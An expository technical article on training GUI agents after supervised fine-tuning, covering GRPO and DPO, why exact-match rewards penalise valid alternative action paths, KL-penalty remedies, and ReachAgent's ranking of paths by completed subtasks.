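# Training GUI agents with preferences and rewards after supervised fine-tuning, and scoring alternative correct action paths

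## GUI agents, imitation training and the second stage

A GUI agent is a model that operates software through its graphical user interface. It reads the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls until it has carried out an instruction. Programs that replay recorded clicks have existed since the 1990s, but they break when a button moves. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, date the current kind of agent from about 2023, when developers began to build on models that take in both images and text. GUI agents are for the large body of software that has no programming interface. Where an application has one, using it is usually faster and more dependable, as their survey points out.

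Developers usually train GUI agents in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The second stage uses preferences or rewards to improve on this imitation. Most published experiments on the second stage use open models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to the much larger commercial agents.

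### What the agent receives and what it emits

At each step the agent receives the instruction, a screenshot of the current screen and a history of what it has done so far. The history matters because a screenshot doesn't show everything the agent needs to know. For example, a product page can look the same whether or not the product is already in the cart. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the history as a list of one-line descriptions of earlier actions. Other systems also include earlier screenshots.

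The agent responds with one action. Each action has a type (click, type, scroll and so on) and the details it needs: a screen position for a click, a string for typed text, a direction for a scroll. Yang and colleagues use thirteen types, and clicks make up around 60% of their training steps. Another action declares the task finished, and *UI-TARS* (2025), a widely used family of open agents, adds one for calling the user, for instance when a site requires a login. Many agents write reasoning before the action.

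Mathematically, the agent is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The software carries out the chosen action, a new screen appears, and the agent chooses again. The sequence of screens and actions is called a path.

A shopping task from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ReachAgent*, makes a convenient running example. The user wants details of a phone, the Xiaomi 14, and a white one in the shopping cart. The recorded path through the shop's app has nine actions:

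1. tap the search icon on the home page
2. type "xiaomi 14"
3. tap the search button
4. tap the phone in the results
5. tap "Add to cart"
6. scroll through the options
7. tap "white"
8. tap "OK"
9. declare the task complete

The task does not require this path. The agent could also reach the product page by browsing the catalogue. On either route, it could look at another colour first, as long as white is selected when it taps "OK".

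### What copying demonstrations teaches

SFT minimises the following quantity, here in the form Yang and colleagues give:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a situation (instruction, history and screenshot), *y* is the recorded output for it, *D* is the collection of demonstrations, and π_θ is the policy with adjustable weights θ. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded output at each step more probable. A step adds 0.22 to the loss if the model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.8, and 3.0 if the probability is 0.05, so training concentrates on steps where the model's prediction is far from the record.

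This works well enough to be the standard starting point, but it leaves three gaps.

One problem with imitation training is that a demonstration shows a single path. Suppose the demonstration clicks the search icon on the shop's home page, and the model gives that click a probability of 0.6 and the catalogue, which is also correct, 0.3. Only the 0.6 enters the loss. Training raises it, and because probabilities sum to one, the catalogue's probability tends to fall along with those of the actual mistakes. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) contrasts GUI tasks with mathematics and code, noting that the same GUI instruction may be completed through different menus, shortcuts or orders of steps, and that a model tied to one route can learn incidental details of it, such as how far the page was scrolled.

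Demonstrations also contain hardly any wrong actions, because annotators check that each step is right. An agent trained on them has never seen what to do when a button fails to respond, and may keep clicking it. Collecting the agent's own mistakes does not by itself solve this because, as *UI-TARS* notes, SFT trains only on the corrected steps, not on the mistakes.

Agents trained by imitation can also drift, because a small error takes the agent to a screen that appears in no demonstration, where it is more likely to err again. Hu and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Stéphane Ross and coauthors that estimates the effect. If the agent errs with probability ε per step on familiar screens, a task of *H* steps should contain about *H*ε mistakes. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, and the expected number of mistakes grows with *H*²ε. For nine steps and an error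 rate of 2%, ignoring constants, the two estimates are 0.18 and 1.62 mistakes.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured the effect on 1,216 desktop test cases. They replayed a real agent's path through its decisive mistake, let that agent continue for zero, one, three or five more steps, and then handed control to the agent under test. OpenCUA-7B, an open agent trained by SFT alone, finished the task in 40.7% of cases when it took over right after the mistake, but in only 19.0% when it took over five steps later. GUI-Owl-7B fell from 28.7% to 10.4%. Some of that decline probably comes from the misleading history the agent inherits, as well as from the number of steps it has to undo.

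Missing mistakes and drift both come from the training data, not from the SFT formula itself. Bu and colleagues trained on recoveries from errors with an ordinary supervised loss and got better recovery. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* let the current agent take up to twenty steps, had a guided version of the same model finish the task from there, and added the successful endings to the demonstrations. Three models' scores rose from the low 30s to over 50% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. Better demonstrations are therefore a serious alternative to a second stage, though a person or a system still has to find the successful endings.

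### The second stage as a loop

The second stage starts from the SFT model. It repeatedly obtains several candidate actions (or whole paths) for the same situation, scores or ranks them, and updates the model to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. On the shop's home page, the candidates might be the search icon, the catalogue and the cart icon. Wu and colleagues describe a typical error in which the agent goes straight to the cart because the task mentions one. A good scoring rule ranks search and the catalogue above the cart. The model can now learn from wrong actions, and other routes can earn credit, provided the scoring rule recognises them.

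Two update methods dominate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected action for the same situation, raising the chosen one's probability relative to the rejected one's without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning (RL) that samples a group of attempts, gives each a numerical reward and compares each attempt with its group. The comparison yields the advantage:

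$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward of an attempt and *G* is the number of attempts in the group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and a larger advantage in either direction changes the probabilities more. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far a single batch can move the probabilities.

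In a group of four attempts at the phone task, one might succeed by search, one by the catalogue, and two might end with an empty cart. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so both successes get +1, regardless of route, and both failures get −1. If only one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success then gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect on training than a common one. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

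### Stored data and live rollouts

One of the two ways to generate candidate actions uses recorded screens. The agent proposes an action for a screen, and a program compares it with the recorded action without running it in an app. Yang and colleagues ran GRPO this way on 40,000 stored steps, sampling eight actions per step. If the agent proposes opening the catalogue from the home page but the recorded action was different, there is no screen to show where the proposed action would have led.

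A live rollout is one attempt at a task, sampled from the current policy in a running app or virtual machine. The agent's actions take effect, so a check at the end can inspect the result, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model with eight rollouts per task across 256 parallel environments. A rollout earned 1 if it passed the benchmark's own checking script and 0 if not, with a penalty for output that the software could not parse. Success on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark behind OSWorld-Verified, rose from 23.5% to 26.0% with GRPO. It reached 29.9% when the researchers also saved past successes and added one to any group of rollouts that had all failed. However, the 128 training tasks came from OSWorld itself, and the gains were much smaller on tasks unlike those in training.

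Live training is slow and can do damage. Hu and colleagues say a single interface step takes half a second to two seconds, and some steps, such as buying a phone, are irreversible. They therefore favour stored data for risky workflows and live rollouts for environments that can reset. They also rightly separate this choice from the choice of update method, since GRPO runs on either kind of data. The DPO pairs in *UI-TARS* combine live and stored data. The agent made its mistakes live, annotators corrected them, and training then used the stored pairs.

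The gain from the second stage varies widely. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 7-billion-parameter model either more SFT or GRPO-style reinforcement learning (RL) on the same demonstrations, using training sets of 16 tasks or more. With equal data, RL scored modestly higher than SFT on tasks like those in training, and the gap was larger on apps the model had not seen. The scores measure agreement with recorded actions, so it is unclear how many more tasks the agent would have completed.

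*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger gain. A 9-billion-parameter model had to drag objects whose response to the cursor changed from one episode to the next, and its success rate rose from 41.3% after SFT to 92.0% after RL. The task was short and artificial, and on two rotation tasks in the same benchmark the model reached only 27.3% and 11.3% after RL.

### Step accuracy and task success

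Step accuracy is the share of an agent's individual actions that match the recorded ones. To measure it, a program shows the agent a recorded screen, compares its action with the recorded one, and moves on to the next recorded screen even if they don't match. Task success is the share of whole tasks the agent completes. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live phone tasks, measures this by checking the final state of each task.

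The phone example shows that step accuracy can rank an agent that fails the task above one that completes it. An agent that follows the recorded path except for tapping "black" at step 7 matches eight of the nine actions, a step accuracy of 89%, but puts the wrong phone in the cart. A second agent uses the catalogue instead of the search icon and looks at blue before choosing white. Tested on the recorded screens, it misses at steps 1 and 7 and scores 78%, but it completes the task when run in the app.

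Some evaluations on stored data also report whether the whole path matched. This is stricter, but no better at measuring whether the agent achieved the user's goal. One mismatch fails the task, whereas a live agent can explore and recover, as *UItron* (2025) observes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) likewise criticizes matching against one recorded path because it ignores other valid paths and the agent's ability to recover.

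Wu and colleagues' agent clicked in the right place on 83% of steps. It matched the entire recorded path on 39% of tasks, about what 83% accuracy per step would give over the average task of 4.8 steps. It succeeded on 46% of tasks when any path that achieved the required subtasks counted. The second stage of training barely changed step accuracy (83.34% before, 83.32% after) but raised task success slightly, from 44.85% to 46.37%.

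The gap is wider in Yang and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model. Plain SFT reached 45.7% step accuracy and completed 5.2% of AndroidWorld tasks. A variant that put more weight on the action than on the reasoning before it had slightly lower step accuracy, 44.5%, but completed 13.0% of the tasks. Adding RL raised step accuracy to 55.8% and task completion to 25.2%.

Models can also rank differently on stored benchmarks and in live tests. Qu and colleagues found that UI-Venus-72B averaged 74.1% step accuracy across five stored benchmarks, compared with 65.5% for GUI-Owl-7B, but GUI-Owl-7B scored slightly higher on AndroidWorld, at 66.4% to 65.9%. Across the six models they compared, step accuracy tracked live success more closely when each model's history included its own earlier reasoning and actions, wherever these had matched the record, rather than only the recorded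 steps.

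## Why rewarding only the recorded action penalises correct ones

When the second stage runs on stored data, the scoring rule can compare the agent's action only with the one in the demonstration. An exact-match reward gives credit when the two agree within a set tolerance. On the home page of the shop app, it rewards a tap on the search icon but not a tap on the catalogue, although both lead to the phone. GRPO then makes the catalogue tap less probable, as it would a real mistake.

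### Computing the reward

Yang and colleagues use a typical rule:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,\big(r_{\text{type}} \times r_{\text{text}} \times r_{\text{click}}\big)$$

Each term is 0 or 1. The format term is 1 if a program can parse the output, and the type term is 1 if the agent chose the recorded kind of action. A click must fall inside the box around the recorded button. Typed text must have a word-level F1 score above 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that appear in the recorded text and the share of the recorded words that the agent typed. Because the three accuracy terms are multiplied, one mismatch leaves the action with only the 0.1 for format.

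Suppose the recorded search text is "xiaomi 14". Typing "xiaomi" gives an F1 of 0.67 and earns the full reward, while "xiaomi 13" gives exactly 0.5 and fails. "xiaomi 14 pro" gives 0.8 and passes, although it is a different phone. The tolerance therefore accepts a few wrong actions, but the bigger problem is correct actions that fail.

*HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the terms instead of multiplying them, and scores a click as 1 − *d*, where *d* is its distance from the recorded position. A tap on the catalogue therefore earns some credit, but the amount depends on how near the catalogue is to the search icon, not on whether the tap leads to the phone.

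Builders have good reasons to use such rewards. They take few resources to compute, because the comparison needs no running app. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 300 rounds of RL in about 16 hours on eight GPUs. The rewards are also dense, since the nine-step phone task yields nine rewards instead of one at the end. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) that they are hard to exploit. An agent can hardly earn the reward without doing what the annotator did.

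### Partial verifiability

Yang and colleagues call the weakness of such rewards partial verifiability and define it as follows. Let *A\**(*s*) be the set of actions that correctly advance the task in situation *s*, and let *ã*(*s*) be the recorded one. Leaving the format term aside, the reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde a(s)\}$$

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It is partially verifiable if

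$$\tilde r(s,a) = 1 \Rightarrow a \in A^*(s), \qquad \text{but} \qquad \tilde r(s,a) = 0 \not\Rightarrow a \notin A^*(s)$$

In words, a match shows that the action is correct, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is wrong.

A step in a phone task often has more than one valid action. For *MobiBench* (2025), Im, Jo and colleagues had annotators mark every acceptable action at each step of 508 phone tasks, and counted 2.95 per step on average. They calculate that scoring against a single recorded path has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. That figure applies to an agent that chooses evenly among the valid actions. An agent fresh from SFT favours the actions annotators usually take, so its rate is probably lower. Even so, *MobiBench* found that scoring against one path understated agents' performance by up to 16 percentage points. When annotators for *AMEX* (2024) rechecked an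 older set of phone tasks, they also sometimes marked both the recorded action and a model's different action as correct.

### What step accuracy implies about task success

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on task success that separates what matching measures from what it misses:

$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

- *J* is the probability that the agent completes the task.
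- *H* is the maximum number of steps.
- *M* is the probability the agent gives to the recorded action, averaged over the recorded screens. Step accuracy estimates it.
- *η* is the average probability it gives to valid alternatives on those screens. Stored data with one action per step can't reveal this number.
- *C* measures how far the agent's situations differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio between how often the agent meets a situation at some step and how often the dataset contains it.

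*M* and *η* add up to the probability of a valid action, so the bracket is the probability of an invalid one on a recorded screen. Multiplying by *C* allows for the agent meeting difficult screens more often than they appear in the dataset. Multiplying by *H* adds up the risk over all the steps, because the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the error probabilities at each step.

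Suppose two agents each match the record 80% of the time on five-step tasks, with *C* = 1. The first agent's mismatches are mostly valid alternatives, so *η* = 0.15 and only 5% of its actions are invalid. Its success rate is at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75. The second agent's mismatches are all mistakes, so its bound is 1 − 5 × 0.20 = 0, which guarantees nothing about its success rate. If errors were independent at each step, the first agent would complete about 77% of its tasks and the second about 33%, despite their equal step accuracy.

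Training can even raise step accuracy while success falls. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision, which can be applied to the shop's home page. Search is the recorded action, the catalogue is also correct, and the cart is a mistake. At first the agent taps search with probability 0.2, the catalogue with 0.7 and the cart with 0.1. Later the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The agent's score against the record rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while its chance of a correct tap falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

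Setting *C* to 1 was optimistic. Yang and colleagues treat the history as part of the situation, so a first-step situation can't recur at step five. In a dataset of five-step demonstrations, first-step situations make up a fifth of the data but all the situations the agent meets at step one. *C* is therefore at least 5, even for an agent that never strays from the recorded screens. The 0.75 still holds for such an agent, because we can add up its errors step by step without using *C*. With *C* = 5, however, the formula gives −0.25, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is more useful for showing what step accuracy leaves out than for predicting success rates.

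The theorem also rests on three assumptions. The first is that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, which excludes an agent that runs out of time on harmless steps, such as switching back and forth between blue and white. The second is that the agent stays within situations that occur in the demonstrations. An agent that opens the catalogue has left those situations, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover agents that act on the alternatives counted in *η*. The third is that the recorded action is always correct.

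### When the demonstration is wrong

That last assumption often fails. Yang and colleagues found errors in the action type or click position in roughly 20% of AndroidControl, a widely used set of recorded phone tasks. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, judged about 30% of the same benchmark to be ambiguous, to have several valid actions or to have a wrong label. After they corrected it and accepted clicks anywhere on the correct button, Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose by about 15 points to 76.5%. Some of that rise came from how they chose which tasks to correct. They looked for faulty tasks among those that three strong agents, including this model, had all failed, so the corrections could only raise its score.

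A wrong label is worse for training than a missing alternative, because it rewards a mistake and gives the correct action a negative advantage. The bound also fails, because *M* counts copied mistakes as valid actions. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, up to 0.20 of an agent's *M* = 0.80 could come from mistakes it has learned to reproduce.

Before SFT, Yang and colleagues had a separate model predict each recorded action ten times, and they dropped the steps where fewer than three predictions matched the recording. This filtering raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's step accuracy by 4.5 points. But a low match rate can mean either that the label is wrong or that the model prefers another valid route. The filter drops the step in either case, so it probably also removes some of the steps where alternatives matter most.

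### Testing a one-path reward

Wang and colleagues measured the harm in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a general open model, in MobileGym, a simulator of phone apps whose internal state a program can inspect. In one run, a full goal check gave a reward of 1 to any attempt that reached the goal and ended properly. In the other, the attempt also had to follow one reference sequence of operations. Both runs used the same tasks, apps and starting data. In the second run, other routes still worked in the simulator but received no reward.

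The untrained model completed 180 of 465 test episodes (38.71%). Training with the full goal check raised this to 240 (51.61%), a gain of 60 episodes, while training with the one-path reward raised it to only 191 (41.08%), a gain of 11. The full-check result varied by about one point across three random seeds, so noise is unlikely to explain the 10.5-point gap between the two rewards.

In the one-path run, the agent reached the goal in 600 of its 1,536 training attempts, but 267 of those successes received no reward because they did not match the reference.

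One group of eight attempts at deleting an alarm shows how the one-path reward affected the updates. Six attempts deleted the alarm through its edit sheet, one deleted it with a long press, and one failed. The reference path used the long press. Under the one-path reward, the mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, using the divisor *n* − 1 = 7, which reproduces Wang and colleagues' figures. The long press gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = +2.475, and the other seven attempts each get (0 − 0.125) / 0.354 = −0.354. Under the goal check, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is the same.

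| Attempts | Alarm deleted? | Advantage, one-path reward | Advantage, goal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 through the edit sheet | yes | −0.354 each | +0.354 each |
| 1 by long press | yes | +2.475 | +0.354 |
| 1 failure | no | −0.354 | −2.475 |

The one-path reward penalises six correct solutions as much as the failure. It also penalises the failure much less, shrinking its advantage from −2.475 to −0.354. All seven successes took three actions, so attempt length, which matters elsewhere in the study, does not affect this result.

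In other groups, the reward left the model with nothing to learn from. On a question about driving costs, six of eight attempts succeeded, but all six tapped the text field before typing, whereas the reference action was to type directly, so all eight rewards were zero. Rejecting correct attempts did no harm in a weather task, because all eight succeeded and the goal check would also have given them equal rewards, and so no update.

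This experiment used one model and one simulator, its reward compared whole paths instead of single steps, and the model had no SFT on the reference paths before RL. A model that has already learned to copy the demonstrator will match the reference more often, so the reward should penalise fewer of its correct attempts. Yang and colleagues' results fit that expectation. Exact-match RL without any correction raised their 3-billion-parameter model's AndroidWorld success from 13.0% after SFT to 21.7%.

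### Two remedies when there is only one demonstration

MobileGym's full goal check needs a running app and a program that can read its state. Yang and colleagues propose two changes to GRPO for builders whose only data is recorded screens, each paired with one action.

The first is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a fixed copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

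$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Training subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient *β*, from the objective it maximises. Many recent RL recipes for maths and GUI agents set *β* to zero.

Suppose the SFT model gives search a probability of 0.6, the catalogue 0.3 and the cart, which is a mistake, 0.1. If training changes these to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the divergence is 0.34. If it removes only the cart, leaving search at 0.67 and the catalogue at 0.33, the divergence is 0.11. The penalty is therefore smaller for dropping mistakes than for abandoning every route except the recorded one.

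Yang and colleagues also connect the penalty to their bound. If the divergence is at most *ε* in every situation, then

$$C \le C_{\text{ref}} + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}, \qquad \eta \le \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

where *C*<sub>ref</sub> is the value of *C* for the SFT model, *ρ* is the frequency of the rarest situation in the data, and *δ* is the average probability that the SFT model gives to anything other than the recorded action. A small *ε* thus limits both quantities that step accuracy misses. The limit on *C* is extremely loose, though. With *H* = 5, *ε* = 0.02 and a situation that occurs once in 40,000 steps, it allows *C* to grow by 40,000. And the limit on *η* is a ceiling on valid alternatives. It makes step accuracy a more reliable guide, but it does not make the agent better.

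The ablation on the 3-billion-parameter model tests whether the penalty helps. It measures step accuracy on a corrected version of AndroidControl, and the middle column counts a step as correct if at least one of four sampled actions matches the recorded one.

| Training | Step accuracy | A match in four tries | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.5% | 64.6% | 13.0% |
| RL, *β* = 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
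| RL, *β* = 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| RL, *β* = 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| RL, *β* = 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

Without the penalty, RL improved first-try accuracy but made a match within four tries less likely than before RL. Measurements of entropy, or how spread out the model's choices are, confirm that it had become less varied. A small penalty prevented this. The best AndroidWorld result is only four tasks out of 115 ahead of the result with no penalty, so the table alone is weak evidence. A model trained with plain SFT before RL improved by a similar amount, from 17.4% to 20.9%, which adds some support. On stored web tasks, however, first-try accuracy was slightly higher without the penalty (43.8% against 42.7%).

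It is a little surprising that such a small coefficient matters. At *β* = 0.001, a divergence of 0.34 adds a penalty of about 0.0003, which is tiny next to a reward of 1. But the divergence in training covers the whole output, including some 200 tokens of reasoning, so the penalty may work mainly by keeping that text from drifting.

### How well offline scores track live ones

The penalty had a clearer effect on the link between step accuracy and task success. Yang and colleagues saved copies of their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models at intervals during RL and tested each copy both on stored AndroidControl steps and live in AndroidWorld. Without the penalty, the correlation between the two scores fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and the rank correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Training reward rose about equally in both settings, so it did not reveal that test scores later declined without the penalty.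 The reported p-values imply only about fourteen copies in each setting, many from the same run, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

A further experiment supports the explanation that the trouble comes from long tasks with several valid routes, not from GRPO itself. Yang and colleagues trained without a penalty on tasks that only require clicking a described element. These tasks have one step and one right answer, so a mismatch is a mistake. They saw no comparable decline, and scores on two separate clicking benchmarks rose together, with a correlation of about 0.98.

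Across the six models Qu and colleagues compared, step accuracy accounted for 48% of the variation in AndroidWorld success. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched slightly fewer recorded steps than Qwen2.5-VL-3B (54.5% against 56.7%) but completed four times as many live tasks (52.0% against 13.0%).

### Smaller negative updates

The second remedy leaves positive advantages alone and shrinks the negative ones, since those are the ones that may be undeserved. Yang and colleagues multiply each negative advantage by

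$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat p,\; 1)$$

where *p̂* is the share of the group that matched the record, and *λ*<sub>0</sub> and *κ* are settings. If most of the eight samples match, the model has settled on the recorded action and the rest are more likely to be real mistakes, so they get the full negative update. If few match, the others may well include valid alternatives, and the update is smaller.

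For the 4-billion-parameter model, *λ*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and *κ* is 1.5. One match in eight gives *λ* = 0.69, which would shrink the −0.354 in the alarm group to −0.243. Two matches give *λ* = 0.88, and three or more would leave the −0.354 unchanged. With this rule, the model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a difference of four tasks. On WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 tasks on locally hosted websites, its average over four runs rose from 22.2% to 24.4%.

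The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the penalty. Yang and colleagues say the remedy is sensitive to its settings, and they chose different settings for each model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the settings shrink negative updates by less than 4%, and only when exactly one sample matches. For the 7-billion-parameter model, *κ* is negative, which reverses the logic so that updates shrink only when seven of the eight samples match.

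Multiplying all negative advantages by a constant gave the 3-billion-parameter model AndroidWorld success rates of 19.1% and 20.0%, compared with 25.2% for the paper's own method. This suggests that shrinking every negative update does harm. But the scores listed for the paper's method are identical on every benchmark to those listed elsewhere for the KL penalty alone, so the comparison doesn't show that the adaptive rule helps a model of this size.

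### The cost of staying close to the demonstrator

Training on stored demonstrations with one action per step can still produce a much better agent. Yang and colleagues' two stages together raised general models' success on AndroidWorld from 27.0% to 42.6% at 4 billion parameters and from 30.4% to 42.6% at 8 billion, with no live rollouts in training. Gains were smaller on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, where success rose from 21.7% to 25.7% at 4 billion parameters and from 19.3% to 28.0% at 8 billion.

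The KL penalty protects alternative routes that are already likely under the SFT model, such as a catalogue route at 0.3, but makes unfamiliar ones harder to learn. Raising a route's probability from 0.001 to 0.3 produces a divergence of about 1.46, more than four times the divergence from collapsing onto the search icon in the earlier example. This hardly matters with an exact-match reward, which doesn't push the new route up anyway. It starts to matter when a builder adopts a better reward that credits other routes but keeps a strong penalty out of habit. Even with exact matching, the strongest penalty in the ablation left AndroidWorld success at 20.0%, below the 21.7% without any penalty.

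Smaller negative updates have a different weakness, because they apply to every mismatch alike. If one of eight samples taps the search icon and the other seven are split between the catalogue and the cart, the rule softens the updates against the catalogue and the cart equally. The catalogue still never gets a positive advantage. To give it one, the builder needs some evidence that the catalogue leads to the phone.

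## Ranking paths by completed subtasks: the ReachAgent procedure

A map of the app that records which page each tap opens can supply that evidence. With it, a program can follow the catalogue route to the product page and give the agent credit for taking that route. In 2025, Wu and colleagues at Xiaomi built an early training procedure on this idea for ReachAgent, the agent in the phone example. The procedure splits a task into subtasks, ranks paths by the subtasks each one completes, and turns the ranking into preference pairs.

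### Reaching a page and operating on it

The agent completes a reach subtask when it arrives at a given page, by whatever route. It completes an operate subtask when it carries out a given operation there. In the phone task, it has to reach the product page for the Xiaomi 14 and then add a white one to the cart.

Wu and colleagues argue that agents trained step by step tend to pick whichever element looks most relevant to the task, without considering the whole path. The agent that opens the cart too early makes this mistake. Their first stage, SFT, therefore trains on whole tasks, on reaching a named page, and on carrying out an operation on a page. The second stage uses the subtasks to rank paths.

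### The page graph

The tasks come from Mobile3M, a map of 49 popular Chinese apps that Wu, Xu and colleagues built and describe in *MobileVLM* (2024). Their program ran each app in an emulator, tapped, scrolled and typed on the elements of each page, and recorded which page came next. It searched breadth-first, exploring pages near the home page before going deeper. The result for each app is a directed graph whose nodes are pages and whose edges are the actions that lead from one page to another. The 49 graphs contain 3.1 million recorded pages.

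With 50 possible actions per page, four steps lead to 50⁴ = 6.25 million pages, many of them near-duplicates. The program therefore compared each new page with the five most similar pages in the graph. If fewer than five elements and less than 30% of the pixels differed, it treated the two as the same page and drew an edge to the existing one.

This merging lets a program check a reach subtask regardless of route. If search and the catalogue both lead to the phone, the graph has one product page with two ways in, and the program only needs to check whether a path passes through that page.

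Wu and colleagues filtered paths from the graph, attached written instructions, and marked the pages and operations each task requires. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark built on the same graph, automates most of this work. It samples several paths between the same start and end pages. A model then describes each page, infers the purpose of each action and picks out details that changed along the path, such as a chosen colour. These details fill the gaps in an instruction template, and any path that passes the same key points counts as a solution.

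### Four levels

ReachAgent's ranking has four levels. Let *L\** be the length of the shortest path that completes the task. From best to worst, a path *τ* is

$$\begin{cases}\text{Golden} & \text{if it completes every subtask and } |\tau| = L^*\\ \text{Longer} & \text{if it completes every subtask and } |\tau| > L^*\\ \text{Incomplete} & \text{if it leaves a subtask undone}\\ \text{Invalid} & \text{if it contains an action that cannot run}\end{cases}$$

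Suppose no path completes the phone task in fewer than the nine recorded actions, and reaching the product page takes five taps through the catalogue but four actions through search. The levels are then as follows.

| Actions so far | Next action and what follows | Level |
|---|---|---|
| none | search icon, then the rest of the recorded path | Golden (9 actions) |
| none | catalogue, product page, then the recorded ending | Longer (10 actions) |
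| none | cart icon, then declare the task complete | Incomplete |
| none | tap a button that the page does not have | Invalid |
| steps 1–6 | "white", "OK", declare complete | Golden (9 actions) |
| steps 1–6 | "blue", "white", "OK", declare complete | Longer (10 actions) |
| steps 1–6 | "black", "OK", declare complete | Incomplete |

The exact-match reward gave the catalogue path the same score as the cart path. ReachAgent ranks the catalogue path above the cart path, but still below the search path because it takes one more tap. If the catalogue path took three taps, it would be Golden and the recorded path would be Longer. If it took four, both would be Golden.

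### From levels to pairs

"White" and "black" after step 6 can form a preference pair, because the agent chooses between them in the same situation. The procedure marks the action from the Golden path as chosen and an action from a lower-ranked path as rejected. DPO then trains the agent on these pairs.

Of the 259,742 rejected actions, 48,013 came from the agent itself. The other 211,729 (82%) were random picks from the page's list of possible actions. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports 259,725 recorded steps in the training set. There is thus about one pair per recorded step, with a random action used where the agent made no mistake.

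It also means that the histories in the pairs are probably recorded. The agent may learn not to tap "black" after six correct steps, but it gets no practice recovering from that mistake. The second stage therefore does little to reduce the drift that imitation training causes.

### What random negatives teach

Most random actions are easy to reject. For a coffee app page where the user is customising a drink, *BacktrackAgent* lists all sixteen actions, including "back", "reset recipe" and scrolling left. An agent that has just finished SFT would rarely choose any of these.

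Suppose that on the shop's home page, the agent taps the cart icon with probability 0.1 and the settings icon with probability 0.001, and both are mistakes. Training it never to tap the cart prevents one mistake in ten visits, while training it never to tap settings prevents one in a thousand. But DPO works on ratios of probabilities, so cutting the probability of tapping settings from 0.001 to 0.0001 changes the ratio as much as cutting the probability of tapping the cart from 0.1 to 0.01. Training can therefore make good progress on the DPO objective with almost no effect on what the agent does.

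Random negatives still have some value. *WEPO* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter web agent on preference pairs whose rejected actions were random page elements. Its step success was 56.6% with one rejected element per step, 61.1% with three and 62.4% with five. Choosing the elements by their distance from the correct one raised step success to 57.7% with one and 63.5% with three, so three chosen this way worked better than five random ones.

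There is also a theoretical reason to avoid a uniform draw. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the ideal distribution of rejected responses when the chosen ones come from the reference policy:

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here π\* is the policy that training aims for, and *β* is a DPO setting. The formula starts from the SFT model's behavior and gives extra weight to actions the target policy would take less often. The cart icon fits that description much better than the settings icon. The result is only a guide here because ReachAgent's chosen actions come from Golden paths, not from the SFT model.

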